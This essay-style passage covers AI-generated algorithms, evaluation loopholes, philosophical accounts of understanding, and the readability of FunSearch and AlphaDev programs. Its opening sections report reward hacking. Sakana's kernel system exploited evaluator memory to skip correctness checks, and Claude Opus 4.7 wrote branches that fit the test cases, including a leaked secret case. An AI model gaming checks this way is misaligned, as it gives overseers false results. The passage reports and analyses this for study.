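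The best-known case involves *GPU kernels*, short programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics chip. AI models spend most of their computing time in these kernels, so faster ones are valuable. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.34 times, with speed-ups of up to 381 times on particular operations, and was accompanied by a "verified" dataset of about 30,000 kernels. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI apologised and admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance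 Gains*).

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how one such exploit works. The evaluator first runs a trusted version of the operation, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. The candidate then reserves space for its own output without clearing it, and may receive the same memory. If it writes nothing, the evaluator still finds the right answer there and records a very fast success. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this exploit among the common ones on the lab's widely used kernel benchmark.

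*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later measured how much such loopholes inflated the results of a newer version of Sakana's system. The system sped up 200 KernelBench tasks by an average factor of 3.13, but by only 1.49 when tasks with known flaws were excluded. Some individual kernels had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

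Evaluators for mathematical problems have similar holes, and AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited one in the positivity check. A check that tested only whole numbers would accept cos(2πx), which equals 1 at each of them and −1 halfway between. A bound on the function's slope can close this loophole. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the test points are a distance h apart, then values above Lh/2 at all the points prove that the function is positive between them too. Georgiev and colleagues also saw candidates exploit unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the problem set-up.

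A candidate can also score well because it suits the chosen test cases, without breaking any check. Gallego had three leading language models speed up kernels for scientific computing and cryptography, then ran the best versions on a case the search had never used. Of 53 kernels that had become at least 5% faster on the search's tests, 16 showed no real gain on the new case. Eleven of these had code that favored the tested cases and was slow or wrong on others. Three used a general strategy that suited only the tested conditions. The other two were sound improvements, but the new case could not run faster because the hardware was already at its limit.

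In one of the 11, every test case used polynomials of degree two. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special branch for degree two that made the kernel 8.14 times faster, but with degree three it ran at 0.90 times its original speed. This technically met the instructions, which forbade hardcoding such values, because the kernel read the degree at run time and then branched on it. Another kernel was 36.5 times faster on the tests but gave wrong answers on the new case, because a constant was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion in a branch that the tests never ran.

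Three task descriptions accidentally mentioned the test case that was supposed to be secret. In four runs, the models wrote a special branch for that case without being asked to cheat, so those kernels passed. The branches disappeared when Gallego removed the mention. There is a similar concern that AI models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

How often this happens varies widely. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) compared visible test scores with results on hidden tasks and found that 73.8% of kernel optimizations improved only the visible score. The share was 46.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems. Longer searches create more opportunities to cheat, and the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. But more search doesn't always lead to more cheating. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that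 cheating on 38 unseen kernel cases became rarer as a series of agents rewrote their own software, although it could not identify which changes were responsible.

Restricting what a candidate algorithm can do leaves less for tests to check. In *From Intents to Algorithms*, Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026) searched for rules that route traffic through a network. A candidate could only rank requests and paths, while trusted code enforced the limits on capacity and delay. They proved that, under stated assumptions, no candidate could break those limits, however bad its ranking, so only the quality of the routing depended on tests. On 150 unseen cases, evolutionary search added very little over random search with the same budget. The evolved rules achieved 0.958 of the best possible value on average, compared with 0.952 for random search.

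### Overfitting and useful specialization

Fitting an algorithm closely to its tests is sometimes acceptable. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for what to discard when a processor's *cache* is full. The cache is the small, fast memory that holds data the processor may soon need again. The classic rule, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. A simulator evaluated the rules by replaying recordings of real programs and counting how many instructions the processor completed per clock cycle.

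An early candidate, Policy12, appeared to beat the best existing rule, Mockingjay, by 3% in one set-up and 4% in another. But Policy12 was sending some data past the cache, which the simulator did not support. That data was lost, and the time needed to write it to main memory was not counted. The simulator's code contained a check against this, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulator run faster. Nothing else in the simulator could catch the error, because it had no definition of a correct result.

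A later candidate, Policy31, was a legitimate improvement. Simulating a billion instructions could take more than 12 hours, so the search scored candidates on at most 100 million. The researchers then ran promising ones for the full billion. Some gains disappeared in the longer runs, but Policy31 kept its lead and beat Mockingjay by 0.9% on 19 programs from SPEC 2006, a standard benchmark.

But the longer runs used the same 19 programs, so they didn't test how the rule would do on other software. Mockingjay, for example, was the best earlier rule on SPEC but was 9.5% slower than plain LRU on recordings from Google's data centers. When Gupta and colleagues ran the search with those recordings as the tests, it took two days to find a rule 5.3% better than the best earlier one for that work.

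The researchers also let the search adjust 13 settings in Policy31 separately for each SPEC program, which raised its lead over Mockingjay to about 2.4%. This figure is evidence about those programs only, and treating it as a result for programs in general would ignore the overfitting. The close fit is still useful, because a chip could load different settings for each program. Even for these programs, the 2.4% may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tuned and measured on the same recordings, and a program's next run may have different data.

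Lange and colleagues found that Sakana's kernels for two simple operations lost speed on inputs of a new size, while those for a more complex image-recognition block kept their advantage. Georgiev and colleagues had some success in getting AlphaEvolve to produce programs that worked across many sizes by showing it the best known solutions only for small cases. Someone still had to prove that such a program worked for every size. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve does not replace this step.

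### What tests catch that proofs leave out

A test runs the whole system, including the compiler, the chip and anything else nobody thought to specify, while a proof covers only what its statement mentions. Tests are therefore valuable even for algorithms that have a proof. Learning components usually lack an exact specification, so they depend almost entirely on tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote one of Gallego's kernels, a multiplication routine used in cryptography, and made it 2.10 times faster in the mode that the search tested. In another mode it gave the right answers but ran at 34% of its original speed. The code contained no suspicious branch, but in the second mode the compiler copied the routine into the program 15 times instead of three, and the chip ran out of *registers*, its fastest storage. Running the kernel in that mode was enough to reveal the slowdown, which neither a proof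 that the output was correct nor a careful reading of the code would have shown.

Unusual test inputs also exposed the memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof of the compression program running on it did not cover. Tests are most useful in this way when they run the real system instead of a model of it. Policy12 succeeded only in a simulator. On a real chip, programs whose data kept vanishing would soon have crashed or produced wrong results, even if nobody had specified that data must not vanish.

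## What it is to understand why an algorithm works

A proof or a long run of passed tests does not necessarily show why an algorithm works. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what such an explanation would be, mostly with theorems in mind. Their answers are easiest to compare on one small algorithm.

Casting out nines is an old method for catching mistakes in multiplication. It reduces each number to a single digit by repeatedly adding its digits, counting 9 as 0. The product of the two factors' digits, reduced in the same way, should match the answer's digit. In 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, the factors reduce to 1 and 8, whose product is 8, and the answer's digits add up to 26, which also reduces to 8.

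The method works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For numbers below a million, a computer can prove this by trying them all. We can also write 10 as 9 + 1, 100 as 99 + 1 and so on:

5,678 = (5 × 999 + 6 × 99 + 7 × 9) + (5 + 6 + 7 + 8)

Every term in the first bracket is a multiple of 9, so the remainder depends only on the digit sum. Both arguments are valid, but most people would say only the second explains anything.

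### What makes a proof explanatory

Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, traces the distinction to ancient Greece and quotes a complaint from a French logic textbook of 1662 that proofs by contradiction force us to agree without showing why a result is true. The mathematician David Gale denied that the distinction existed but later changed his mind.

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a *characterizing property*. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) describes this as a property that only one member of a family of similar objects has. The proof must make it evident that the result depends on the property, so that we can substitute another member of the family and see what changes. For casting out nines, the family is the number bases, and base ten's characterizing property is that ten is one more than 9. The same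 proof works in base eight with 7 in place of 9, which the computer's million checks do not show.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, Philip Kitcher held that an explanation is an instance of a pattern of argument that helps to unify what we already accept. The second proof does well by this standard because the same pattern of argument gives other divisibility tests. Since 10 = 11 − 1 and 100 = 99 + 1, alternately adding and subtracting a number's digits gives a test for divisibility by 11. Since 999 = 27 × 37, adding the digits in blocks of three gives a test for divisibility by 37.

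Lange's own proposal starts from what people find striking about a result. Typing the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal of a calculator keypad forwards and then backwards gives a number such as 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Checking each one proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. The block test for 37 proves all sixteen cases at once. If the middle digit is m, the outer two are m − d and m + d, and the two blocks add up to 222m, which is 6 × 37 × m. This proof treats all sixteen numbers alike, so it reflects the shared behaviour that made the result striking. It also shows that the equal spacing of the digits matters. A path that turns a corner, such as 1, 2, 5, gives 125521, which is not divisible by 37.

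Many of Lange's examples involve symmetry. Suppose someone picks a number p at random between 0 and 1, makes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and flips it 2,000 times. Every number of heads from 0 to 2,000 has the same probability, 1/2,001. A page of integration proves this, but the terms cancel only at the end and for no visible reason. The mathematician Paul Zeitz prefers to imagine that the random-number generator that produced p also produces a new number for each flip, and the flip is heads if that number is below p. There are then 2,001 random numbers, and p is just the first of them. It is equally likely to have any rank among them, from smallest to largest, and its rank determines the number of heads.

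With casting out nines, people notice that the order of the digits doesn't matter. The second proof uses this symmetry. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so every position counts equally.

Steiner, Kitcher and Lange would therefore all prefer the second proof, but they would disagree about other cases. For Lange, it makes no sense to ask for a proof that explains why 4,827 leaves a remainder of 3, because that fact has no striking feature. Steiner did not require a striking feature. Kitcher's verdict on the same proof can change when someone finds a new use for its pattern. No account has won general acceptance.

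### Knowing what would make a difference

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward holds that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if things had been different. He developed this account for causes, but it can also be applied to casting out nines, where changing the base or the divisor changes what the method can do and shuffling the digits does not.

This is hard to apply to mathematics, because a theorem could not have been false. Some philosophers accept that and reason about impossible cases. In one example described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider what would have happened to cicadas that emerge every 13 years if 13 had not been prime. The problem mostly doesn't arise for algorithms, because anyone can change a step and run the new version.

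A second difficulty is that a person could compile a long list of what changes with what in an algorithm and still not know why it works. Similarly, if we could not arrange our stamps in a 9 × 9 square, we would not have 81 stamps, but the fact that 9 × 9 = 81 does not explain why we own 81.

Henk de Regt and Alison Hills turned from the explanation to the person who has it. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) notes that de Regt ties understanding to scientists' skills. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), he asks whether they can see a theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. Someone who understands casting out nines sees at once that it will miss swapped digits, so the wrong answer 7,006,562 passes the check as easily as the right one.

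Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) lists abilities such as following an explanation, giving it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. A pupil told by her teacher that the method works "because ten leaves a remainder of 1" knows the reason but may not know what to do in base eight. People who read an AI model's correct explanation of its own algorithm can be in the same position.

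### Four working tests

These philosophers disagree about what an explanation is, but they largely agree on what someone who has grasped one can do. That gives four tests for explanatory understanding:

1. *Predict where the method fails.* Casting out nines misses every error that changes the answer by a multiple of 9, including all swaps of digits.
2. *Change the method and foresee the effect.* With 11 in place of 9, the check catches any swap of two different neighboring digits. The swap changes the alternating sum by twice the difference between them, which is never a multiple of 11.
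3. *Simplify it.* Only the remainder matters, so we can cross out 9s, and pairs such as 4 and 5, before adding anything.
4. *Carry the idea to a new problem.* Since 4 = 3 + 1, adding up a binary number's digits in pairs gives a test for divisibility by 3.

The person has to answer before seeing the outcome. Otherwise anyone could pass the first test by searching for failures and the second by running the changed program. The cases should also be new, since a person can memorize an explanation along with its standard examples.

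An explanation can do better on one test than on another. Grochow and Moore's triangle derivation of Strassen's scheme generalizes to larger matrices, but it doesn't show what makes the best known schemes for those matrices possible.

None of the tests requires the explanation to be a proof. D'Alessandro argues in *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* that even within mathematics many explanations are not proofs, and that philosophers have been too quick to assume otherwise. This matters for parts of AI models because people can often prove very little about them.

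### The four-colour theorem

The best-known case of a proof that people could not follow predates modern AI. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border match. In their 1977 proof, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain one of 1,834 arrangements of regions, and they used a computer to show that none of them can occur in it. The checking took over a month, according to Duede and Davey's *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*.

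People do understand why *six* colours are enough. The regions of a flat map have fewer than six neighbors on average, so at least one region has five or fewer. Leave that region blank and colour the others by the same method. Its neighbors use at most five colours, so a sixth is free. This argument passes the working tests. On the surface of a ring, the average can be as high as six, so some region has at most six neighbors, and the same steps give seven colours. Some maps on a ring need all seven. Swapping colours brings the number for flat maps down to five. For the last step, from five to four, people understand the plan of the proof but have to rely on a machine for the 1,834 checks.

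In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had made mathematics partly an experimental science. He held that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results. Pure reasoning can't establish that premise, because it is a claim about a piece of equipment.

Duede and Davey side instead with Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who recalls having proved a lemma this morning relies on the reasoning she remembers, without first testing her memory by experiment, unless she has reason for doubt. Appel and Haken knew exactly what their program did at each step, and it did what they would have done by hand. They could therefore have *a priori* knowledge of the theorem, meaning knowledge that rests on reasoning alone.

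A neural network is different because nobody knows what method it follows. Duede and Davey imagine one that has never misjudged whether four colours suffice for a given map, and that approves all of Appel and Haken's cases. Its record would be strong evidence, but only the kind that passing many tests provides. If an AI system instead writes out a proof that is checked by a program people understand, Duede and Davey hold that we again have a priori knowledge, even if the system is opaque and the proof is too long to read.

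This is a good argument about knowing *that* a theorem is true, for which someone has to understand the checker but nobody has to understand the proof. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought people quarrelled over the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result, not because they really doubted it. He compared them to a beginner who has a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then finds that the list isn't what he wanted. Thurston's complaint would apply whether Tymoczko or Burge was right.

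### An oracle for the smallest circuit

Even if a machine could find any algorithm and prove anything true about it, we might still not understand why the algorithm works. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow considered such a case in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023). He supposed that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Computers could then find the smallest possible circuit of logic gates for a task such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities, but Fortnow thought we would have "no clue why that circuit works".

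Ryan Williams, another complexity theorist, replied that the same power would find the shortest formal proof that the circuit is correct. It would also find proofs of other true claims about the circuit, if reasonably short ones exist. We might not be able to follow these proofs, but a proof assistant could check them. Fortnow concluded that we could then answer any question about how the circuit works, though perhaps without understanding it.

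Suppose this oracle returns the smallest circuit that decides whether a 64-digit binary number is divisible by 3. We could ask whether the circuit still works without a certain gate and get a proved answer. With enough such questions, we could get the right answers for the first two working tests without being able to predict any of them ourselves. A better question is whether some group of wires carries the sum of the first ten pairs of digits, but only someone who knows about adding digits in pairs would have a reason to pick it out of billions. Even then, the answer might be no, because a circuit often saves gates by using the same ones for several calculations.

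Williams's reply therefore deals well with the fear that the circuit is wrong or has a weakness someone has thought to describe. It helps less when a person wants to simplify the method or apply it to a new problem, because the person must then supply the idea. The situation is also less hypothetical now, since the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 came with a proof before people understood it.

Fortnow also suggested asking AI systems to explain themselves. He had used Google Translate on a Hungarian obituary of the mathematician Vera Sós. Hungarian pronouns have no gender, and the program used male pronouns for her. ChatGPT corrected them and explained that Vera is a woman's name. A reader asked how anyone could know that this was the real reason. The second working test offers a way to check by replacing Vera with a man's name. If the name was the reason, the pronouns should change.

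### Whose understanding counts

People are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, then to write out how each one works and rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. People overrated their knowledge of facts and film plots much less.

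Well-written explanations from machines may strengthen this illusion. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through the new ones. Even a polished version can make every step look equally easy, whereas a human author's awkward passages show readers where to slow down. The polished text can be "easy to read and hard to learn from", so a reader's sense that an explanation is clear is weak evidence that they understand it.

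Understanding also comes in degrees, and a rule that someone must understand a result needs to allow for this. Heidari and Mohseni accept that no scientist understands everything she uses. They ask that the community remain able to explain, check and contest a result, and that it pass this ability on. They accept relying on a human expert because the expert still understands the result and others can question her. The working tests fit this view, since a group can pass a test that none of its members could pass alone. The tests also allow for partial success, as when people can explain why six colours are enough but not why four are.

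If a group can hold the understanding, perhaps an AI system could hold it for the rest of the group. Heidari and Mohseni do not rule out that AI systems might one day count as members of the scientific community. They still want people to understand, partly because an accurate system may not stay accurate in new areas and may not pursue human ends. Ruling out either problem requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system. They concede that this reason would matter less if people had solved alignment and could verify it. Their other reasons, that understanding is valuable in itself and that a society can't govern what it can't contest, would matter just as much.

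Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, raise the possibility that future discoveries will rest on new mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. Waiting for people to understand it might then only slow progress. Shalyt and colleagues still favor explicit theories, partly because a system that only predicts offers no principle that an experiment could prove wrong, and people can only retrain it.

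A machine that passed all four tests would understand the algorithm in the sense used here. If it warned people about a coming failure, they would benefit as much as if they had foreseen it themselves. But if the machine were wrong or gave no warning, people who did not understand the algorithm themselves would probably learn of the failure only when it happened.

Waiting for understanding also has drawbacks. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and still use lithium without one. They would let people use such discoveries, label them as verified but not yet understood, and prioritize explaining them.

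### The mathematicians' dispute of 2026

For most of history, reading a proof was the only way to confirm it, and *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points out that understanding came as a by-product of this checking. Proof assistants have separated checking from understanding. Tao describes five stages that a solution should go through. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it, and finally it enters the textbooks in its best form. AI has mainly sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up before the later ones. In August 2026, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but no expert had offered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

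On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which others then simplified and taught. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers will break this link, and that students will lose problems they could have learned from. They also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to credit earlier work. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed the paper.

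Some mathematicians who care about understanding did not sign the Fields medallists' letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is in crisis, but he sees a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He did not sign because he did not want to tell a large share of them, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

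Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians already build on theorems they do not fully understand, and that the proof classifying the finite simple groups is too long for any one person to absorb. He sees machine-verified theorems as simply more tools. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medallists' view of what mathematics is for but blames the profession, which has long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

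The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026), expects something similar in his field. He finds it disturbing that fewer economists may carry the field's main ideas in their heads, but he thinks the benefits of AI to economics will be enormous. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that funders will stop paying for human comprehension once machines can both find and check proofs.

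Few of these writers deny that verifying a result differs from understanding it, but they disagree about how much understanding is worth once the result is certain. They offer little evidence that would settle this. Tao argues that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory. The circuit bound that OpenAI overlooked in its matrix multiplication proof is a small example in his favor. Nguyen could answer that a better AI system would have noticed the bound too.

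The organizers of STOC 2027, a leading conference on the theory of computing, write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI lets people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. They worried about talks whose speakers could not answer basic questions. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each person may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merit. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665 even with the five-paper limit.

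The video tests some of the abilities on Hills's list, since an author has to follow the explanation and retell it. It is weaker evidence that the author would pass the four working tests, because authors may use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk. Reviewers watching a recording also can't ask what would happen if the problem were slightly different, though the audience at the conference in June will be able to.

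## Whether readable code is already understood

When a search returns a computer program, people can at least read it, unlike the billions of weights in a neural network. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, counted this as an advantage of FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve. They reported that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers.

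A reader can know what each line of a program tells the computer to do and still be unable to follow what the program does with a particular input. Someone who can follow every step may still lack explanatory understanding, which is knowing why the program beats the alternatives and when it would stop beating them. FunSearch's results include a case where reading the code helped a great deal and one where it helped very little.

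### A packing rule with eleven branches

*Bin packing* is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. It comes up in cutting materials and assigning jobs to computers. In the *online* version, each item has to go into a bin as soon as it arrives, before anyone knows what comes next. A common rule, *best fit*, puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. *First fit* puts it into the first bin in line that has enough room, and *worst fit* puts it into the emptiest bin already in use.

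FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin, with the item going to the highest scorer. In one benchmark, the bins hold 150 and the item sizes are whole numbers drawn evenly from 20 to 100. The best function for it depends only on the gap, which is the space that would remain in the bin after adding the item:

| Gap | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
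| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The new function's choices are easy to follow. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives and two bins have 55 and 70 units of space left, so adding it would leave a gap of 15 or 30. Best fit chooses the first bin, which would have the smaller gap. The new function scores the bins 0.97 and 0.99 and chooses the second.

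Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. With 1,000 items, the excess was 2.47% for the new function and 4.94% for best fit. They briefly explained that the function fills a bin if the fit is tight and otherwise tends to leave enough room for another item. No item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 18 or 19 can never be filled.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, noticed that an empty bin is always available and that the function always scores it 0.99, because even the largest item leaves a gap of 50. A bin with a gap of 8 to 21 scores lower, so it is never chosen. The differences between 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 therefore have no effect, and five of the eleven branches in the code can be deleted. A reader who wondered why a gap of 9 scores less than a gap of 10 would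 find no reason.

This left a much simpler rule, which applies best fit to gaps below 7 and otherwise first fit to gaps above 21. Herrmann and Pallez tried it on 1,000 random sequences of 500 items. The rule used the same number of bins as the original function on 68.8% of the sequences and never differed by more than one bin. Both used about 2% fewer bins than best fit.

They also found that best fit did better than FunSearch's function with fewer than about 90 items. This is probably because leaving room for later items helps only if enough of them arrive. The results from 2023 fit this explanation. With 120 items, the function's excess was 5.30% against 5.81% for best fit, a much smaller lead than with 1,000. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had presented the growing lead as evidence that the function generalizes to larger problems. It does, but the same trend also suggests that it would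 do worse than best fit on small ones.

### A shorter formula that was harder to explain

In a second benchmark, the bins hold 100 and the item sizes cluster in the low forties. FunSearch's best function for it, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, takes only three steps. Let s be the size of the item, b the room left in a bin, and c the room left in the emptiest bin.

1. Give each bin the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
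2. Reverse the sign of the score wherever b is greater than s.
3. Subtract from each bin's score the score of the bin before it.

With 100,000 items, the function's excess was 0.03%, compared with 3.79% for best fit. Anyone with a calculator can follow its steps, and the first two are fairly easy to interpret. After step 2, only a bin that the item fits exactly has a positive score, and among the others an empty bin nearly always scores highest. On their own, these steps would open a new bin for almost every item. Step 3 changes this by making each bin's score depend on whichever bin comes before it. Herrmann and Pallez write that they could get no further from the code alone.

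They turned to experiments instead. After step 3, a bin scores well if it is nearly empty or if the bin before it is nearly full, so they compared c14 with worst fit on each of 50,000 items. When both rules chose a bin already in use, it was usually the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit did not. This happened mostly when worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20, a number that does not appear in the formula.

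The function therefore takes an exact fit if there is one. Otherwise it applies worst fit to the bins where the gap would exceed 20, and if there are none, it opens a new bin. Only about 8% of items in this benchmark are smaller than 20, so smaller gaps are again hard to fill. This description is approximate, and c14 departs from it noticeably.

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that a completely opaque program would have needed the same kind of analysis. This goes slightly too far, because reading the formula suggested the comparison with worst fit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also described the general strategy of avoiding small gaps. But Herrmann and Pallez judge interpretability by whether someone could have predicted from the code that the function would beat best fit. They conclude that no one could have done so for c14, or for a later function from another system, EoH, whose formula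 doesn't involve neighboring bins.

### Two thresholds in place of the formula

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule of their own with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If placing the item would leave a gap of at most a in some bin, the rule uses best fit. Otherwise it excludes bins where the gap would be below b and applies first fit or worst fit to the rest, opening a new bin if necessary.

On the first benchmark, with a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used on average 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's function and 2.71% fewer than best fit. On the second, with a = 1 and b = 21, it beat c14 by 0.12% and best fit by 3.39%. The 0.12% lead is too small to matter much, but it shows that a rule with two adjustable numbers can perform as well as the whole formula. Tuning those numbers took minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch had needed about a million samples from a language model.

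Herrmann and Pallez could also adapt their rule to new item sizes and bin capacities by retuning a and b, and it still beat the standard rules. In one of these tests, c14 did so badly that its results did not fit on their graph. They can also predict when their rule will fail. For example, if every item has size 1 and the bins hold 150, the rule with b = 24 stops filling each bin at 126, so it uses about 19% more bins than necessary.

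Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing in advance that something better than best fit existed may have helped them, and FunSearch deserves credit for showing this. But they doubt that the problem was hard, because they found no earlier work on online packing in which random item sizes have a minimum above zero. Earlier theorists had studied sizes spread evenly from zero upwards. With those sizes, small items keep arriving to fill the gaps, and best fit is close to optimal if the largest item is at most half a bin.

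### A symmetry in the cap-set code

Reading the code was more useful in FunSearch's work on *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of grid points with no three on a line. Each coordinate in the grid can be only 0, 1 or 2, and lines that leave one side come back in on the opposite side. In two dimensions, a cap set can contain at most four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions.

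In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. Four of 140 runs produced a cap set of 512 points, more than anyone had found before. A computer can easily check that no three of these points are on a line, but the check doesn't describe the set.

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains how the researchers found a description. The first 128 points that the program added contained no zeros, and they were half of the 256 such points. The code compared the second coordinate with the eighth, the third with the seventh, and the fourth with the sixth. The researchers counted these matches and found that the program had chosen exactly the points with at least two. Half of the 256 points meet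 this condition because each pair matches half the time, which makes two or three matches as likely as none or one. With some further conditions, the same idea described the other 384 points. The full description resembles that of a 112-point cap set in six dimensions, which Raymond Hill published in 1973.

A second discovery helped with the larger question of how fast the biggest cap sets grow. If the largest one in n dimensions has cₙ points, the nth root of cₙ approaches a fixed number, called the *capacity*, as n increases. The capacity is at most 2.756, and the best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180. Such lower bounds come from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 coordinates each, which raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

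The researchers wanted to know what the program was doing, so they ran FunSearch again with a score that also penalized programs for giving high priority to vectors the rules would reject. They hoped the priorities alone would then describe the set better. The new program was longer but clearer. The only thing it used about a coordinate's position was the remainder after dividing by 4, which sorts the 12 coordinates into four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within any group left a vector's priority unchanged.

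The program might still have accepted one vector and skipped its rotated version, so the researchers checked the set itself and confirmed that it was symmetric. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which are far fewer, so FunSearch could handle more coordinates. It found a full set with 15 coordinates, which it had failed to do without the restriction, and then a set of 237,984 vectors with 24 coordinates. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a further gain more than four times as large as that from the original find.

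Romera-Paredes and colleagues had therefore learned something from the code that they could apply to a new problem, which is one of the four working tests of understanding. But they were also fortunate that the search returned symmetric sets, since fewer than 1% of full admissible sets of the first kind have this symmetry. All three runs that found a full set found a symmetric one. The researchers think this happened because FunSearch favors short programs, and a symmetric set takes less information to describe.

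Their understanding was also partial. The program behind the 2.2202 record adds up square roots and powers of 0.02 and 0.95, and it is far from obvious why these numbers work.

### The instruction that AlphaDev left out

AlphaDev, another Google DeepMind system, worked with individual processor instructions, which are harder to read than ordinary code. It built short sorting routines by adding one instruction at a time, treating each addition as a move in a game, and a neural network learned which moves led to correct and fast routines. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) reports a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version in the comparison.

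The human version loads the numbers A, B and C into the processor's registers, puts two of them in order three times, and stores the result. Ordering a pair takes four instructions: one copies a number, one compares the pair, and two swap the numbers if necessary. With three instructions for loading and three for storing, the total is 18. The three ordering steps are:

1. Put B and C in order, so that B ≤ C.
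2. Put A and C in order. The larger is the largest of all three numbers. Call the smaller one m.
3. Put m and B in order. The smaller is the smallest of all three.

AlphaDev left out the copy at the start of step 3. The human version copied m so that it could output m as the smallest number if m was less than B. But m is either A or the C from step 1, and that C is at least B. So if m is less than B, it must be A, and the register meant for the smallest number already holds A.

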